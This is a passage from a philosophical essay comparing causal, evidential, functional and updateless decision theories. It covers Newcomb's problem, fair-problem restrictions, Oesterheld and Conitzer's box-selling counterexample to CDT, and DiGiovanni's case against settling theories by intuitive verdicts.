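In each column of boxes, the two-boxers are $1,000 richer, but on average they are far poorer. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, and it also occurs in medicine. Suppose patients who took a drug did worse than those who didn't in each of two groups, but better overall. If the groups are young and old, the researcher should compare patients of the same age, because the drug can't have changed anyone's age. If the groups are patients with high and low blood pressure at the end of the trial, comparing within groups may hide a benefit, because the drug may have worked by lowering blood pressure.

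If the treatment is an act, the contents of the box are like a patient's age, since the act can't change them, but if the treatment is a theory that the agent adopts before the prediction, they are like blood pressure, since adopting the theory can change them. The comparison with medicine helps us see what each side is measuring, but we have to decide what the treatment is before running the trial.

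### Why there is no neutral measure

Caspar Oesterheld claims more generally that no neutral measure of performance could settle the choice between CDT and EDT. To measure how much better a choice turned out than its alternative, one has to say what would have happened otherwise, or whom to compare the agent with, and the theories disagree about this. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT holds the contents of the boxes fixed, while a follower of EDT lets them vary with the act, as they do between real one-boxers and two-boxers. Each theory therefore scores higher on the measure that matches its own idea of an option's value.

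Even if counting money doesn't require a theory, one still has to decide which people to count, and why it matters to an agent that *other* people in different circumstances earned more. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* makes a similar point with an imaginary choice between floating and falling. It would be strange to judge a decision theory by its answer, because nobody can choose to float. The essay argues that a perfectly predictable choice is also unlike the choices we are used to, so we can't rely on our ordinary sense of what makes one choice better than another.

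*You're Not One "You"* accuses FDT's defenders of arguing in a circle about the smaller coin-toss game. They count it in their theory's favour that, before the toss, its followers can expect to gain more than followers of EDT. But this measures success from the position of an agent who hasn't seen the coin, and the dispute is about whether an agent who *has* seen it should choose from that position. Among people who see tails, those who pay lose $1 and those who refuse lose nothing. A defender of EDT who appealed to that result would be arguing just as circularly. The essay criticises FDT's defenders in particular because they are the ones who usually appeal to performance.

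Greene's argument avoids the charge in one respect, because he gives a reason for his choice of measure, which is that being rational shouldn't be an obstacle to success. But Schwarz denies this claim about rationality, and although someone who accepts it can use the experiments to decide which theory to prefer, the experiments don't test the claim itself.

Schwarz prefers his own test, which compares the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. Among people who are simply placed in front of a full transparent box, followers of CDT get $1,000 more than followers of FDT. He thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better on this test.

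A commenter objected that some of these situations are impossible. If a blackmailer were a perfect predictor, he would never threaten a follower of FDT, so she would never have to refuse him. If he is imperfect, she may have to refuse him, but only rarely, and she still does better on average. Schwarz answered that he meant his predictors to be fallible. He agreed that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but he doesn't think that makes FDT the right theory. He added that he couldn't prove his own test was better.

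### Fair problems

Anyone who wants to rank theories by results also has to exclude some problems, such as the one in which an eccentric pays every program that doesn't run UDT. Greene compares counting such problems to rejecting a flu drug because somebody poisoned all the patients who took it.

Defenders of FDT and UDT therefore count only fair problems, in which an agent's payoff depends on what she would choose and not on how she reaches that choice. Greene calls nearly the same condition "theory-extensionality", and Yudkowsky earlier called such problems "decision-determined".

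The restriction makes it possible to score policies without mentioning theories. If an agent's prior matches the problem and she can do the calculations, no theory can give her a better average score than UDT. But this result is nearly trivial, because the class of problems and the score together define success as having the best policy, and followers of UDT look for the best policy.

The restriction also assumes that it is fair for a payoff to depend on what an agent *would* do. Schwarz points out that a causal theorist can deny this and call Newcomb's problem unfair, because how well an agent does depends on the contents of a box, which the agent can't influence. If the class were limited to problems in which payoffs depend only on the act and on facts that the act neither influences nor reveals, CDT, EDT and UDT would all give the same advice. If there were no restriction, each theory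 would do badly in at least one problem. UDT therefore has an advantage over the others only under a restriction between these two extremes.

There is some reason to draw the line there. A lender wants to know whether a borrower would repay a loan and usually doesn't care why. But people sometimes do care about someone's reasons. Someone may distrust a friend who has kept every promise if they learn that he did so only because he calculated that it was in his interest. The friend's reasoning affects how others treat him even if it never affects what he does, and it isn't obvious that a theory of rational choice should ignore this.

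Fairness also leaves it unclear whether varying the agent's theory means varying it for other people who follow it too. Schwarz imagines a man deciding whether to have children, who is sure that they would make him miserable but would much prefer a miserable life to never having existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have been born. So if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable.

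Suppose life is worth 10 to the son without children and 4 with them, never existing is worth 0, and his father had a 90% chance of doing what his own theory recommended. If we change only the son's theory, the father's choice stays the same, and the son gets 10 by following CDT and 4 by following FDT. If we change the theory for both of them, a son who follows FDT has a 90% chance of existing, for an expected value of 3.6. A son who follows CDT exists only if his father made a mistake, for an expected value of 1. FDT does better on the second comparison only because that comparison counts people who were never born as having done badly.

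### An offer to lose money

These arguments all require choosing which agents to compare. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, try to avoid that choice with a case where a follower of CDT gives away money he could have kept by doing nothing. Newcomb's problem isn't such a case, since the two-boxer always leaves with at least $1,000. He also expects the large box to be empty, so he won't pay more than $1,000 to play.

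A seller offers a man two boxes for $1 each. He may buy one or neither. Yesterday she predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him *not* to buy. They both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and he can't randomise in a way she can't foresee.

Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing the $3, so he should expect to lose 25 cents:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

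A follower of EDT therefore buys nothing. A follower of CDT doesn't treat his purchase as evidence of what she predicted. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and let p₀ be his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, because the three probabilities add up to 1. At least one of the boxes must therefore have a probability of 1/2 or more, which makes it worth at least

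0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

So he buys a box. As soon as he has done so, he thinks it is probably empty and regrets buying it.

This case is worse for CDT than Newcomb's problem is. A two-boxer can truthfully say that, given what was in the boxes, taking both made him $1,000 richer. The buyer can't say anything similar, because with the contents of the boxes held fixed, three times out of four buying leaves him $1 worse off than refusing, and the rest of the time it leaves him $2 better off. On average he loses 25 cents by buying, so he does badly even if we score him only on what his act *causes*. His remaining defence is that buying looked best by the beliefs he held before he took account of what he was about to do. CDT likewise recommends pressing the psychopath button while the agent is nearly sure that she won't press it. Joyce's remedy for that case, letting her opinions settle before she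 acts, won't help here, because some box looks worth buying whatever the buyer's opinions are.

The 25 cents is only an expected loss, and defenders of CDT and EDT disagree about how to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether the buyer will accept this offer. The buyer can't bind himself to refuse the boxes on Tuesday. He foresees that he will buy one, and he evaluates that future purchase as an outsider would, so he expects to lose 25 cents on it. He pays the 20 cents, although he could have kept all his money by declining both offers.

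But this version needs a comparison of policies after all. If the buyer can't control what he will do on Tuesday, he can't choose on Monday to decline both offers, and Hedden would say that declining both isn't one of his options. Given what he will do on Tuesday, paying on Monday is sensible. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that someone who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if she knew she would follow CDT on Tuesday. The sale of the boxes without the extra step is the stronger test of CDT as a theory of acts.

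### What a causal theorist can reply

Any advantage over guessing is enough for the seller, as long as she adjusts the prize. This answers a causal theorist who might deny that anyone could predict him well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put in $2.10 instead of $3. A follower of CDT will think that some box is worth at least $1.05, but the one he buys will be worth only 0.45 × $2.10, or about 95 cents. People are often this predictable even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against human opponents and won 61% more often than it lost.

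Tossing a coin would protect him if the seller couldn't foresee how it would land. But under CDT, tossing a coin is never strictly better than buying whichever box looks best, so he might just as well settle ties alphabetically. The seller could also watch him and empty both boxes if he tossed a coin. He would then have a causal reason not to toss one, and the original problem would return.

He might say instead that CDT isn't meant for such cases and shouldn't be judged by them. This reply is awkward for someone who prefers CDT to EDT because of Newcomb's problem, which is very similar to these cases.

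A third reply concerns the cancellation fee. Most philosophers don't mind that CDT's advice changes once Newcomb's predictor has made his prediction, because the agent can no longer influence what is in the boxes. But in the seller's case, the prediction has already been made by Monday, and nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer's view of the purchase changes only because it has become his present choice.

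He could also modify CDT. One proposal is to choose only an act that CDT would still rank best if he knew he was going to perform it. None of his three options meets this condition. If he knew he would buy one box, buying the other would look better, and if he knew he would buy neither, buying either would look better because both would probably contain money. Another proposal is to follow the policy that CDT would have recommended committing to before the first decision. This saves him the 20 cents on Monday, but it makes no difference if the sale is his only decision.

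The second proposal also makes the right choice depend on trivial details. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. Under this proposal, she should take one box because her first decision comes before the prediction. If nobody had offered her the peppermint, her first decision would have come after the prediction, so she should take both.

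A more promising change is to give up exact probabilities. The buyer might consider several sets of probabilities, including one that makes box 1 probably empty and another that makes box 2 probably empty, and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. He will then refuse both boxes. He will still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is better by $1,000 whichever probabilities he uses.

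Pluralists about acts have answers too. Neither buying nor refusing stably maximises CDT's quantity, so Spencer's agent moves on to a more evidential quantity and refuses. Under Nozick's weighted sum, if a box is worth 50 cents by CDT's standard and −25 cents by EDT's, the agent refuses only if she gives EDT more than two-thirds of the weight. With the EDT weight of 0.1 that gave plausible answers in the earlier cases, she buys.

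Oesterheld and Conitzer call the case a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT, and it is at least a serious one. But it doesn't show that acts and policies need a single theory, because a split theorist can replace CDT with EDT, or with a modified form of CDT, as her theory of acts. Followers of EDT refuse the seller's offer, but they still take both boxes when they can see a million dollars in the large one.

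### Principles before verdicts

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, extend the criticism of performance measures to rationality in general. They argue that every precise definition of "winning" either permits a very wide range of beliefs and decisions or sets an aim unrelated to what the agent ultimately wants, unless one adds substantial assumptions.

Avoiding sure losses has the first fault. An agent with exact probabilities can avoid them, but so can an agent whose opinion about tomorrow's rain is a range of probabilities, if she rules out certain plans in advance. The requirement therefore gives no reason to be one kind of agent rather than the other. Relying on rules that have worked in the past has the second fault. It is sensible only if the future will resemble the past in the relevant ways, which is especially doubtful for problems nobody has faced before. Clifton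 and DiGiovanni conclude that we also need principles that we don't justify by their results. One example is the principle of indifference, on which an agent should give equal probabilities to possibilities she has no reason to distinguish.

One commenter on *Winning isn't enough* complained that he knew of nobody who thought avoiding such losses could settle everything. Another defended talk of winning as a reminder that an agent's choices can affect which situations she gets into, as in the transparent Newcomb problem. That reminder is useful, but the unity view and the split view disagree about whether those effects still matter once she is in the situation.

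If results can't settle the matter, intuitions about cases may not either. DiGiovanni has since argued that they can't justify a theory. He imagines a friend who went to a casino to play a new dice game whose odds were too complicated for him to work out. The friend says it just seemed obvious that he should play, so he gives a high probability to winning. The friend's reasoning is backwards, because his view of the odds ought to support his decision to play. DiGiovanni thinks decision theorists do something similar when they start from a verdict, such as that one should cooperate with an exact copy of oneself, and then look for a theory that implies it. Saying that an agent should cooperate means saying that she has sufficient reason to, so the verdict can't itself be one of the reasons.

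DiGiovanni thinks a verdict can still help us find reasons, which we must then judge on their merits. A player might cooperate with her copy because cooperating is good evidence that the copy will too. She should then ask whether she is willing to act for the sake of good news, which many people reject when they think about the smoking lesion. Or she might think that she is the algorithm both copies run, so that her choice settles what both of them do. She then needs an independent reason to think she is an algorithm and not just a particular human being. DiGiovanni suspects that many defenders of FDT think of themselves this way because it gives the verdict they want.

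DiGiovanni doubts that a verdict about a case should carry any further weight once someone has thought hard about the case and found no reason that supports it. One objection is that a strong verdict may be evidence of a reason that nobody has managed to state. People could tell that the student who reasoned her way out of studying for her exam had made a mistake, even if they couldn't say what it was. DiGiovanni replies that such intuitions are good evidence only if they have a record of leading us to good reasons, and he has seen no such record for cases as strange as these.

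His method applies to both sides. Critics of FDT have to defend a principle such as Guaranteed Payoffs, rather than just call taking the bomb absurd, and Greene has to defend the claim that rationality shouldn't be an obstacle to success. The method also weakens the argument from the cancellation fee, since showing that someone's choices combine badly doesn't show what was wrong with any one of them. But it gives no way to choose between two attractive principles that conflict. "Take more money when it is certainly there" and "Choose in the way that would serve you best overall" both sound right, and people will probably decide between them using the same sense of what is reasonable that produced their verdicts.

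### What each view accepts as evidence

People who disagree about the two full boxes therefore also disagree about what could support a decision theory. They accept different kinds of evidence and object to different comparisons.

| View | What counts as evidence for a theory | Which comparisons are illegitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unity view, with policies first | Its followers have the best average, judged ex ante, across fair problems | Comparing only people who already see the same thing, or using problems that reward a particular way of reasoning |
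| Split view, with one standard for acts and dispositions | Its verdict on each thing matches the value of that thing's own consequences | Crediting an act with money that an earlier disposition brought in |
| Split view, with a criterion and a procedure | For a criterion, sound principles about single choices; for a procedure, good results when agents use it | Treating the success of a procedure as proof of a criterion |
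| Split view, with separate fields | It works well on the problems of its own field | Faulting a theory of acts for its results when a predictor reads the agent's policy |
| Pluralism about acts | It gives plausible verdicts on many single choices and explains why different choices call for different rules | Assuming that a rule which succeeds in one kind of case must apply in all of them |
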